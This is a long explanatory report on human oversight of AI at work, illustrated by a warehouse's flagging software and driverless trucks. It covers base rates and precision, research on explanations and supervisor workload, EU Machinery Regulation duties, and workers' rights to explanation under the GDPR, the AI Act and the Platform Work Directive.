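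The provider may not have the information either. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn the Act's technical requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for makers of recruitment software. One question is which tools enable supervisors to interpret the output properly. A provider that builds its product on another company's language model may struggle to answer, because the Act entitles it to only a general description of the model. The fuller technical file goes to the authorities. The Act also requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information the provider needs, but Punzi and colleagues expect gaps to remain, because model suppliers have more bargaining power and can invoke trade secrets. Employers and job applicants then lack the information too.

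### Mental models and situation awareness

Human-factors research, the study of how people work with technical systems, separates lasting knowledge about a system from knowledge of its current state.

A supervisor's lasting knowledge of an AI system is a *mental model*, a person's internal picture of how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do. A mental model can be simple and still useful. For example, a team leader who knows that the score drops when people carry heavy goods can predict whose scores will fall when a delivery of paint arrives, even without knowing the formula.

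People often understand a machine by analogy with a person, which is risky with AI. Someone who can do hard sums can usually do easy ones, but AI systems sometimes fail at tasks that people find easy and succeed at hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people respond to this unevenness. They had 577 people work with an AI that drew diagrams, and planted errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its output. People who saw more errors used the AI less, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. This suggests that people who see a system's mistakes learn how often it fails, but not necessarily on which tasks.

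*Situation awareness* is knowledge of what is happening now. In 1995 Mica Endsley, an American engineer who had studied fighter pilots, published the standard account of it, which has three levels. A team leader might go through them on a Wednesday afternoon:

1. *Perceive.* The scores of six pickers on the upper floor have fallen since Monday.
2. *Comprehend.* The goods lift broke down on Monday, so these pickers now carry items down the stairs. The scores reflect the lift and say little about their effort.
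3. *Project.* If nothing changes by Friday, three of the six will fall below the threshold for a warning.

Each level can fail separately. If a dashboard shows only the weekly average, the team leader can't see the pattern and fails at the first level. A new team leader may see the pattern without connecting it to the lift. An experienced one may understand the cause but not know that the software sends warnings automatically on Friday evening. The remedies would be, in order, a better display, better knowledge of the warehouse and better knowledge of the software. The operator of the driverless trucks has far less time to go through the same levels, which places much greater demands on the display.

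The levels also depend on the mental model. A team leader who believes the software corrects for broken lifts will read the same six scores as a sign of laziness.

### What a flag should mean

Suppose the picking software also flags shifts in which a picker may have broken a rule, for example by confirming items without checking them. Of 1,000 shifts, 20 involve a real breach. The software flags 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

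| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real breach | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No breach | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags (27%) are correct. The other 49 are false alarms, because shifts without a breach are so much more common that the 5% wrongly flagged outnumber the 90% of real breaches that are caught.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from evidence, gives the same result. Before any flag, the odds of a breach are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A flag is 18 times as likely in a shift with a breach as in one without (90% ÷ 5%). Multiplying the initial odds by 18 gives odds of 18 to 49, a probability of 27%.

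A flag therefore raises the chance of a breach from 2% to 27%. That is a good reason to look into the shift, but a team leader who sent a warning for every flag would send 49 out of 67 to pickers who had done nothing wrong. The absence of a flag is much more reliable, since only 2 of the 933 unflagged shifts involve a breach.

The provider's accuracy figure can hide this. The software classifies 949 of the 1,000 shifts correctly, so the provider could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. A team leader who took this to mean that 95% of flags are right would expect about 64 real breaches among the 67 flags. Software that never flagged anyone would score even higher, at 98%. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of accuracy "including its metrics", but does not say which metrics. This team leader needs to know the share of flags that are right, which statisticians call *precision*.

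The provider alone cannot supply that number, because it depends on how common breaches are at a particular site. In a warehouse with 100 breaches per 1,000 shifts, the same software would flag 90 of them along with 45 shifts without a breach, so 67% of its flags would be right. An employer can estimate the local figure by investigating every flag for a few weeks and recording how many were right. Finding out how many breaches the software misses is harder, because if only 2 in 933 unflagged shifts contain a breach, a random check of 50 would probably turn up none.

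### Knowing how a model computes and knowing when it fails

Knowing that the scanners work badly in the cold store is more useful for deciding whether to trust a particular flag than knowing every step of the flagging software's calculation. The team leader may know about the scanner problem from experience, without being able to read code, while the engineer who wrote the software may be unaware of it.

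Suppose 24 of the 67 flags come from the cold store, where gloves make scanning erratic, and 21 of those are wrong. A flag from the cold store then has a 13% chance of being right (3 of 24), compared with 35% for a flag from elsewhere (15 of 43). A team leader who knows where the software fails can therefore tell which flags to doubt most.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures for deciding which failure patterns to teach. *Coverage* is the share of all the system's errors that fit the pattern. The *error ratio* is the number of wrong outputs that fit the pattern divided by the number of right outputs that fit it. In the warehouse, the software makes 51 errors, 49 false flags and 2 missed breaches. Flags from the cold store account for 21 of them, a coverage of 41%, and their error ratio is 21 to 3,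 or 7. The researchers treated a ratio of 0.5, or one wrong answer in three, as high enough to teach the pattern.

Stringham and colleagues tested whether teaching people a language model's strengths and weaknesses helps them judge when to use it. In an earlier experiment, teaching people a model's weak spots had not improved how well they answered exam questions with its help. Stringham and colleagues suspected that this was the wrong test, because someone can correctly distrust an answer without knowing the right one. They asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, taught them descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. Eighteen became better at predicting where the model would fail. People without graduate training in computer science improved more than those with it (0.20 against 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1).

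The study was small, and its participants came from the researchers' own network. Everyone saw the same questions twice, so practice may explain part of the gain. The teaching also made predictions worse on some topics. For questions about moral scenarios, the share of correct predictions fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied descriptions that did not fit. Similarly, a team leader who has learned to distrust flags from the cold store might start to distrust flags from the loading bay, which is less cold.

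Failure patterns also change when the provider updates the model. On a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers found five patterns worth teaching for GPT-3.5-turbo, together covering 38% of its errors, but only one for the stronger GPT-4o, covering 11%. As systems improve, their remaining errors may become harder to describe in a few rules.

### Do explanations help supervisors find errors?

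Designers have several ways to convey when an output deserves trust. For a flagged shift, they might look like this:

| Means | What the team leader would see |
|---|---|
| Confidence display | "Probability of a breach: 27%" |
| Feature-based explanation | The inputs that contributed most to the flag, such as long gaps between scans, with a weight for each |
| Counterfactual explanation | "With two fewer long gaps, this shift would not have been flagged" |
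| Training on real failures | Past flags that turned out to be wrong, with the reasons, studied before starting the job |

A confidence display is quick to read and strongly influences people. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people decided on loan applications with different kinds of AI assistance. When the AI's stated confidence was high, the odds that people followed it were about 3.4 times as great, and they found the task less demanding. Relying on stated confidence helps only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that outputs with a stated confidence of 80% are right about 80% of the time. If the warehouse software showed "90%" beside every flag because it catches 90% of breaches, the display would mislead the team leader.

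Researchers have studied feature-based explanations more than any other kind. In the loan experiment, these explanations did not significantly improve people's accuracy under Cau and Spano's strict statistical threshold.

Counterfactual explanations describe what would have had to be different for the system to reach another result. *Show Me How* (2025) gives the example of a hiring system that rejects a qualified candidate and should at least explain how the candidate could improve their chances. A counterfactual can also show a supervisor that the system flagged a worker for a bad reason. If the system would not have flagged a picker in a different aisle, the aisle is probably the problem. Cau and Spano's participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature-based explanations, but an exploratory analysis linked counterfactuals to better decisions and to following the AI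 more when it was right. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactuals that give a range of values instead of a single alternative. People who saw these understood a price-predicting model better than people who saw feature weights or single-value counterfactuals. They also relied on the AI more often than a control group did, which helps only when the AI is right.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help people reject wrong advice. In the study, 240 people with some experience of used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable. An AI gave them advice that was right in 75% of cases, and some participants saw its reasons in plain language. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7%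 with them, a difference small enough to be chance.

The experiment also tested a more detailed display, which showed the AI's assessments of the photographs and the technical data separately. People who saw it followed more correct advice, but they overrode less of the wrong advice, 35.8% instead of 41.9%. When the two assessments agreed, people took this as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. When the assessments disagreed, people did not use the warning.

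Explanations still improved decisions overall in this experiment, because the AI was right three times out of four and agreeing with it was usually correct. An explanation that makes a system more persuasive can do harm when most of the system's alarms are false. The warehouse flags are right only about one time in four. If explanations made a team leader accept five more flags in every hundred, whether right or wrong, then over 1,000 flags the leader would confirm about 13 more real breaches and wrongly accuse about 37 more pickers.

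Other recent studies found mixed effects. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations about fairness in parole decisions. People agreed with the AI in 56.6% of cases with these explanations and 58.9% without them, but the difference was not significant. The measure counted all agreement, whether or not the AI was right, so it is weak evidence of whether the explanations helped people detect errors.

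Designs that give people reasons to doubt the system have had more promising results. *Evaluative AI* presents evidence for and against the possible answers instead of defending one recommendation. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people used AI to help them report illegal online content. When the AI's answer was a near miss, it harmed people's accuracy less with evaluative AI than with ordinary explanations. Evaluative AI helped less when the AI's answer was out of scope, and there was no evidence that it prevented disproportionate enforcement when the answer was too broad.

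*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested counter-explanations, which argue against the AI's own recommendation. Showing them only when a person's trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved final decisions by 8% to 20%. Showing them every time worked less well, possibly because people stopped reading them closely. To copy this, a warehouse would need a way to estimate how much the team leader trusts the software at a given moment.

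Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour and used volunteers with little at stake. They are reasonable evidence that adding an explanation does not by itself make someone a good supervisor, but weaker evidence about a team leader who has worked with the same software and pickers for two years.

### Do supervisors have the time and expertise?

Critics of explanations argue that they are even less useful to supervisors at work than to volunteers. A recruiter with 18 seconds per file has no time to study feature weights, and a team leader without statistical training may misread them. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) also cites research showing that people without expertise in a task are more likely to rely too much on AI, because they are less able to judge whether an output is correct. The critics think explanations mainly help the provider, who can claim that the system is transparent.

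The evidence supports part of this argument. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked an AI agent's work on computer tasks. A new interface showed them the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. Such an interface can save a busy supervisor time, but it risks making them overconfident.

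The reply is that supervisors need a different kind of understanding, which may take less time. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred approaches that directed their attention, such as looking at borderline grades or at the kinds of answers where the AI was weak. The workshops recorded what participants experienced and wanted, not how many errors they caught, but they suggest that knowing where a system fails matters more when time is short.

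The time problem also looks manageable on the warehouse figures. Fifty pickers work 1,000 shifts in about four weeks, so the team leader would receive three or four flags a working day. At 15 minutes each, investigating them would take a little under an hour. The employer can choose to give the team leader that time, which no explanation can replace.

A team leader does not need to know how the model was trained to find out whether a scanner was faulty. Mishra and colleagues cite research indicating that people's reliance on AI depends largely on whether they can verify a claim for themselves. "Long gaps between scans at 10:40 and 11:15" is useful because the team leader can compare those times with the maintenance log or ask the picker, whereas "Behavioural anomaly score: 0.83" gives them nothing to check. Supervisors also have no independent check on some outputs, such as a prediction that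 an applicant will leave within a year. They can know the system's general record but can hardly tell whether a particular prediction is wrong.

### The AI literacy duty

Article 4 of the AI Act deals with the AI literacy of staff. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. Article 4 covers providers and deployers of AI systems of every risk level and, unlike the rules for high-risk systems, already applies.

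The Digital Omnibus weakened this duty in July 2026. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate or use AI systems on their behalf, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The European Union explains in the preamble that the stricter duty did not suit every kind of organisation and particularly burdened smaller companies. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

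Employers still have to take account of what their staff already know, the context in which the system is used, and the people it affects. An employer that does nothing would breach Article 4, but one that offers its team leaders a suitable course could comply even if some still believed afterwards that 95% accuracy means 95% of flags are right. From December 2027, Article 26 will require more of employers that use high-risk systems, because the people they assign to supervise the scoring software must actually have the necessary competence and training.

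## What must the supervisor of an autonomous machine see and be able to do?

The supervisor of the warehouse's eight driverless trucks sees them only on a screen and may have to decide within seconds. For such machines, EU law specifies what the supervisor must see and which orders they can give. It also settles whether people's safety may depend on the supervisor, a question it leaves open for decision software.

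The 2006 directive that the Machinery Regulation replaces assumed that a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movements. The European Union explains in the new law's preamble that some machinery now depends less on human operators and can learn new actions. Annex III, which sets out the essential health and safety requirements, therefore defines *autonomous mobile machinery*. Such a machine has a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions within its working area without permanent interaction from an operator. Someone who steers a truck by joystick from a control room is legally a driver rather than a supervisor, and other rules apply.

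### The supervisory function

Section 3.2.4 requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function "where relevant". This function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning. A warehouse map that shows eight trucks as moving dots would not show that one has a leaning pallet or has stopped with its forks across a walkway. It could also mislead if the positions were ten seconds old. The Regulation does not list the data or require cameras, so the manufacturer has to work out what a complete view of its own trucks includes.

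The function must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention. Examples are a truck stuck behind a fallen pallet and a truck whose battery will run out on a ramp. In the second case, the alert is useful only if it comes before the truck reaches the ramp. A truck that pauses for a picker and then drives on needs no intervention, and if every such pause set off an alert, the supervisor would soon stop reading the alerts.

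The supervisor can order the truck only to stop, to start, or to move to a safe position and a safe state. They cannot use the supervisory function to steer around the pallet, raise the speed limit, or give the truck a different job. A new job would presumably have to go through separate fleet-management software.

Even these orders are allowed to work only when the supervisor can see the truck's movement and working area, directly or on a screen, and the protective devices are operational. This condition makes the most sense for a restart, because a technician may be kneeling behind the truck. But read literally, it would also, oddly, prevent a supervisor whose camera had failed from stopping the truck. A manufacturer could avoid this problem by making the truck stop by itself when the picture is lost, which would also help meet a separate requirement that a network failure not create a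 hazard.

Finally, the truck must not be able to operate while the supervisory function is inactive. If the control-room computer crashes, all eight trucks have to stop. However, the text refers to the function and does not expressly require a person to be at the screen.

The European Commission is writing a guide to the Regulation that may settle some of these points, though it will not be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *News on the future guide for the Machinery Regulation*, as of November 2026 the Commission had provisionally published four chapters, on other subjects, and was still finalising its explanations on autonomous mobile machines.

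### The truck has to be safe without the supervisor

Under section 3.3, the control system of an autonomous machine must perform the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor orders an action remotely. If the supervisor presses "start" while a picker is standing in front of the truck, the truck must stay where it is.

To protect people, the manufacturer must enclose the machine's working zone with guards or protective devices, fit the machine with devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby, or do both, depending on its risk assessment. Pickers and trucks share the aisles in this warehouse, so the trucks need detection devices.

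The law does not rely on the supervisor here because a machine can travel several metres before a person is ready to take control. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a system for supervising drone fleets, allowed a pilot five seconds to take in the situation before taking manual control. A truck travelling at 1.5 metres per second covers 7.5 metres in that time.

German accident insurers take the same approach in DGUV's *Automated driving vehicles on company premises* (2026). Vehicles in areas that people can enter must drive slowly enough to brake without a collision, and must stop safely as soon as they recognise someone in the immediate danger zone. If the automated driving fails, the vehicle must detect this and reach a safe state. As an additional safeguard, the insurers call for central monitoring, with a means for the supervisor to shut vehicles down, except for the simplest vehicles,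 which follow a single fixed lane.

Jean-Christophe Blaise of the French safety institute INRS warns in KANBrief's *Driverless mobile machines* (2025) that safety scanners cannot cover every situation a moving machine may meet, and that some machines labelled as compliant reach the market before they are fully developed. In his view, safety still depends heavily on organisational measures such as clear working areas, signs and training. A supervisor may notice a hazard that a scanner is not designed to detect, such as oil on the floor, and close the aisle.

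Decision software has no equivalent of the truck's scanner, because no sensor detects that a warning letter is unfair. A provider can build in some limits, such as withholding scores based on too few picks, but if the team leader misses an unfair letter, the next person who might notice is the picker who receives it. A worker can therefore lose a bonus or a job because a team leader was inattentive, whereas an inattentive truck supervisor will mostly just delay work, provided the trucks work as the law requires.

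### What people beside the machine must understand

Pickers in the aisle also need to know what a truck is about to do. Section 1.1.6(g) requires manufacturers to adapt certain machines to respond appropriately to people, for example through words or gestures, and to communicate their planned actions in a way people can understand, such as what they are going to do and why.

This duty applies "where relevant" to machines with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy, so a truck with fixed programming may fall outside it. The machine must communicate its plans to "operators", whom the Annex defines as the people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move it. That includes a technician who clears a fault, but a picker who walks past is an "exposed person", meaning someone in a danger zone. Other provisions protect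 the picker from collisions and from the stress of sharing a space with machines, but this one does not clearly entitle the picker to an explanation.

The DGUV guidance covers everyone in the area. A vehicle must show its operating status and indicate starting, turning, braking and emergencies by light or sound, early enough for people to notice the signal, interpret it, decide and act. DIN's *Industrial trucks* (2026), a draft of the international standard for driverless trucks, has an informative annex on visual and acoustic signals, which means the annex contains recommendations rather than requirements.

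Manufacturers can use lights, sounds, speech, text on a screen or a path projected onto the floor to signal what a machine will do next. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these signals by showing 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot and asking what it would do next. With no signal, people were right about 14% of the time, roughly what they would achieve by guessing among the six answers. Leaning and other body movements raised this to 44%, lights to 58%, speech to 82% and text to 88%. Combining signals did not improve accuracy. People who saw no signal still rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7, so a picker may misjudge a silent truck without feeling unsure.

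*Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) used a wheeled robot, which is closer to a warehouse truck. The study compared the robot's strip of lights with a small humanoid figure mounted on top, which spoke, gestured and turned its head. Ninety-seven people watched videos, and 139 saw the robot in a Munich museum.

| Message | Understood from lights | Understood from speech and gestures |
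|---|---|---|
| "I am turning left" | 33% | 77% |
| "I need your attention" | 39% | 85% |
| "Something went wrong" | 77% | 91% |

Red lights signalled errors fairly well because people already associate red with a fault. When an obstacle blocked the robot, 77% of people recognised an error from the red light, compared with 54% from the talking figure's speech and gestures. Schreiter and colleagues recommend simple lights for a machine's status and richer signals for its intentions.

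On average, people interpreted 65% of the robot's messages correctly online but 35% in person at the museum, with the largest drop for lights. The museum participants were in a screened-off area and had come to watch the robot. Pickers have their own work to do, often in noise and sometimes without a shared language, so a manufacturer that tests its signals only on video will probably overestimate how well pickers understand them.

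These experiments measured whether people understood what a robot was doing or about to do, but hardly examined whether they understood why. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) tested longer plans. Participants played an operator who meets a robot in a warehouse corridor and asks what it is doing. The robot had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. The results favoured ordering the steps by how informative they were over reciting them in sequence. A technician would learn more from a truck's message "I am taking this pallet to door 3" than from a list of its next five turns.

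### Watching without lengthy concentration

The Regulation's requirements for the supervisor seem to be in tension. The surveillance is by definition "non permanent", but the view must be complete and the supervisory function must be active whenever the trucks run. Section 1.1.6(e) also requires manufacturers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". That principle protects the "operator", and the Annex defines the supervisor separately, but a person who starts and stops trucks is probably operating them too.

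The requirements are compatible if the device monitors continuously and the supervisor does not. The supervisor can then see the complete view at any time, and alerts signal when to look. *Attune* (2026), a study of remote robot operators, describes two ways of organising such work. Operators either watch camera feeds continuously or respond to alerts about exceptions. Only the second arrangement is easy to reconcile with section 1.1.6(e).

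But a supervisor who works by exception may not be alerted to a hazard that the truck's own sensors miss, because the alerts depend largely on those sensors. If a truck does not detect that its load is slipping, the supervisor will learn of it when the load falls. Continuous watching might catch the problem earlier, but people do this badly over long periods, as the safety driver in the fatal Uber crash showed. As a compromise, a company could have the supervisor respond to alerts and also check each truck briefly at set times. Cameras or floor sensors that work independently of the trucks would also help.

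A supervisor who has not been watching also needs to gain situation awareness quickly when an alert arrives. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, found that touch signals, with or without a visual display, improved awareness compared with a visual display alone and did not increase workload. The study measured both with questionnaires, so it shows that people felt more aware, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether they spot more hazards.

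### How many trucks can one person supervise?

The requirements in section 3.2.4 set no maximum number of machines per supervisor. But according to *GURU* (2026), US rules for small civil drones prohibit one person from piloting more than one drone at a time without a waiver.

Engineers estimate the limit with a measure called *fan-out*, the number of machines one person can handle at an acceptable level of performance. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives a formula that it credits to Olsen and Goodrich (2003):

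fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

*Neglect time* is how long a machine can run acceptably without attention. *Interaction time* is how long the person then needs to deal with it, including time to understand the situation. If a truck runs for nine minutes unattended and then needs one minute of attention, it takes up one minute of the supervisor's time in every ten. Ten such trucks would take up all of the supervisor's time, so fan-out is (9 + 1) ÷ 1 = 10.

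The supervisor could handle at most ten trucks, and only if they needed help one after another at perfectly even intervals. That would leave no time for two simultaneous alerts, a phone call or a break. In a standard queueing model, trucks need help at random times instead. Each truck in the model runs for nine minutes on average, then stands still until the supervisor, who spends an average of one minute on each truck, has dealt with it.

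| Trucks | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait for the supervisor | Average number of trucks standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39% | 21 seconds | 0.5 |
| 8 | 71% | 75 seconds | 1.6 |
| 10 | 83% | 2 minutes | 2.5 |

With ten trucks, the supervisor still has idle moments because trucks already waiting raise no new alerts. But increasing the fleet from eight to ten adds only about one working truck, because trucks spend more time waiting for the supervisor. Real alerts also cluster more than the model assumes, since one fallen pallet, for example, can stop three trucks at once.

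A truck that stops safely can wait two minutes without endangering anyone, unless it has stopped in front of a fire exit. The number of trucks one person can supervise therefore depends on how long each truck can safely wait. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) found that remote operators of automated road vehicles could handle several requests at once, within limits, and were more satisfied with two than with one. Those limits similarly depended mainly on how long vehicles could be neglected and how many missed requests were acceptable or could go to a colleague.

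Measured times give ceilings similar to the one in the warehouse example. In *FleetScape*'s pilot studies, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Roughly half of these interactions were five-second take-offs, and the rest were either manual control, which took 38 seconds, or route replanning, which took 51 seconds. These figures imply a ceiling of 9 to 12 drones. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work that found a range of 8 to 12 robots.

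One person can supervise considerably more machines when the machines are more independent. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often a single robot arm needed help while it learned various tasks, and estimated that ten such robots would occupy 8.5% to 30.8% of one operator's time. It warns that these averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times".

### What happens to the supervisor's workload

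Fan-out describes how much time the work takes, but it is a poor measure of how demanding the work feels. In *From One to Many* (2024), people found the task harder when more robots in a swarm were active, particularly in longer sessions. *GURU* describes field studies for the US military research agency DARPA in which one person was able to supervise 100 robots of different kinds, although that person's measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload.

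In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) had pilots from the drone delivery company Wing supervise simulated flights over the Dallas area for an hour at a time, with either 25 to 30 drones in the air or 80 to 100. The pilots also had to deal with approaching aircraft and bad weather. Body sensors and eye tracking showed no significant difference in overall workload between the two drone counts. Workload generally stayed in the normal range, and the pilots had good awareness of the situation throughout.

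The evidence from Adams and colleagues is too weak to debunk the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse, although they conclude that it does. The eye-tracking data for the busiest condition came from six pilots, which is so few that the study could easily miss a real difference. Every pilot also did the session with the most drones second, when practice may have made it easier.

The result is also consistent with the fan-out formula. Wing's drones handle most unexpected events themselves, so the pilots rarely dealt with individual drones. They watched the airspace and could pause the whole operation with one decision, which takes about as long for 100 drones as for 30. A warehouse supervisor who has to sort out each stuck truck separately needs more time as more trucks get stuck. Adams and colleagues are probably right that the ratio of machines to people is a poor guide by itself,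 since the kind of help the machines need matters at least as much.

The workload can also change within a shift. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) points out that an operator's workload can jump when robots fail, join or move elsewhere. A number of trucks based on an average day may be too high for the evening rush, when more trucks are running, more pickers are in the aisles and each truck stops more often. If neglect time falls from nine minutes to four while each intervention still takes a minute, the most trucks one supervisor can handle drops from ten to five, and a supervisor with eight can no longer keep up.

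## What can workers find out about AI decisions that affect them, and how can they challenge one?

Supervisors can monitor an AI system on a screen and have some power to intervene. The workers it scores usually can't do either, so they depend on what their employer must tell them and on whether a person must review a disputed decision.

Suppose the picking software also plans shifts. Pickers who score at least 70 get five shifts the following week, and everyone else gets three. One picker spends a week in the cold store with a scanner that keeps failing, and their score drops from 81 to 62. They get three shifts the next week and lose €224, at eight hours a shift and €14 an hour. The team leader approved the roster, perhaps without reading it.

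### Before the first score

From December 2027, the AI Act will require employers to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Under Article 26(7), in the European Commission's online edition, employers have to tell them only that they will be subject to the system. A notice that "from 1 March we will use an AI system to score picking and plan shifts" would probably be enough. The picker would not learn from it about the threshold of 70, or that long gaps between scans lower the score. National rules on informing workers may require more.

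Article 26(11) also requires employers to tell people if a listed high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. This matters most for job applicants, who are not yet workers, but here too the employer only has to disclose that it uses the system.

The GDPR already requires more when an employer makes solely automated decisions. The employer must tell people that it does so, and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. This duty may not apply if the team leader really decides who gets which shifts.

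In practice, many workers are told little about such systems. The European Parliament's resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) cites a survey in which fewer than half of workers said their employer had informed them about its use of digital technologies, while more than half of employers and managers said they had informed workers. Only 18% of workers reported receiving a detailed explanation that covered benefits, drawbacks and their rights.

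### While the software is scoring

The picker can ask for their data before they get a bad roster. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to access their personal data and receive a copy, whether or not software makes the decisions. The employer normally has a month to reply. The picker might receive a list of scan times with 95 gaps of more than three minutes, all on two days in the cold store. They could compare the list with the maintenance log and have wrong entries corrected.

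The AI Act will make it more likely that such evidence still exists, because employers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. But Article 26 does not give workers a right to see those logs, so the picker would still have to use the GDPR to obtain the parts that concern them.

The picker cannot tell from scan times alone how the software arrived at 62 or why 62 meant three shifts, and so needs an explanation of both.

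### What the Court required in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically as not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached this result, the agency gave her a score that suggested very good credit and told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally. An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient. The agency added nothing, citing trade secrecy, and the court that had to enforce the ruling asked the EU's highest court what a proper explanation would contain.

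In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people subject to automated decisions have a right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company cannot refuse to explain a decision because its system is complicated.

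The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. For the picker, such a counterfactual explanation might read: "Without the 95 long gaps on Tuesday and Wednesday, your score would have been 79 and you would have received five shifts." The picker can then contest a specific point by showing that the scanner caused the gaps, which they could not do if told only that the software "takes many factors into account".

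The Court linked the explanation to people's rights under Article 22 to give their view of a decision and to contest it. They can hardly do either if they don't know the reasons for the decision.

Trade secrets can limit what the person sees, but the company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides what to disclose. The Court of Justice therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded access where a business secret was at stake. The picker could still face a long wait. The Austrian customer won a final ruling in 2019, but the Court of Justice did not answer the questions about enforcing it until February 2025.

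### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* applies only if a decision was solely automated. If the team leader approved the roster without considering it, the picker can argue that the decision was solely automated, as drivers successfully argued against Uber in Amsterdam. That argument fails if the team leader studied the score before cutting the shifts.

*Article 86*, as the AI Act Service Desk publishes it, covers more of these decisions. It applies when an employer bases a decision on a listed high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The picker's loss of two-fifths of their pay is probably significant enough, but they would also have to connect it to a right, such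 as equal treatment or fair working conditions.

| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | No person had a real part in the decision | The employer relied on a high-risk system's output, with or without a person |
| What the picker learns | The procedure and principles applied to their data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Human review | Yes, if the employer relies on a contract or consent | No |
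| When it starts | Already applies | In practice, probably with the high-risk rules in December 2027 |

Article 86, the last entry, is in a different chapter from the duties that the EU postponed. But it refers to systems classified as high-risk, and the classification rules for workplace systems also start in December 2027.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and EU or national law can restrict it. It matters more in employment than commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, suggests. The commentary says its practical effect may be limited because it overlaps with the GDPR, but a manager often takes part in employment decisions, and it is then uncertain whether the GDPR right applies. The more serious weakness is that an employer could fully explain why a worker lost shifts and still refuse to reconsider the decision.

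### Stronger rights for platform workers

A picker who gets the same shifts through a staffing app could do much more. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that use automated monitoring or decision systems to organise paid work by individuals at a customer's request, at least partly online. Food delivery and ride-hailing are familiar examples, but an app that sends pickers to warehouses could qualify too. Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) warns companies not to assume that the Directive concerns only the gig economy.

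The Directive also makes it easier to claim employee status. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes an employment relationship, and the platform has to prove otherwise. The rules on automated systems also protect self-employed people.

Platforms must disclose what their monitoring systems track, why, and who receives the data. For decision systems, they must disclose the main parameters, the relative importance of each, and how a worker's data or behaviour affects the result. They must also state their grounds for suspending accounts or refusing payment. Before losing any shifts, the picker would know that long gaps between scans count against them, and how heavily.

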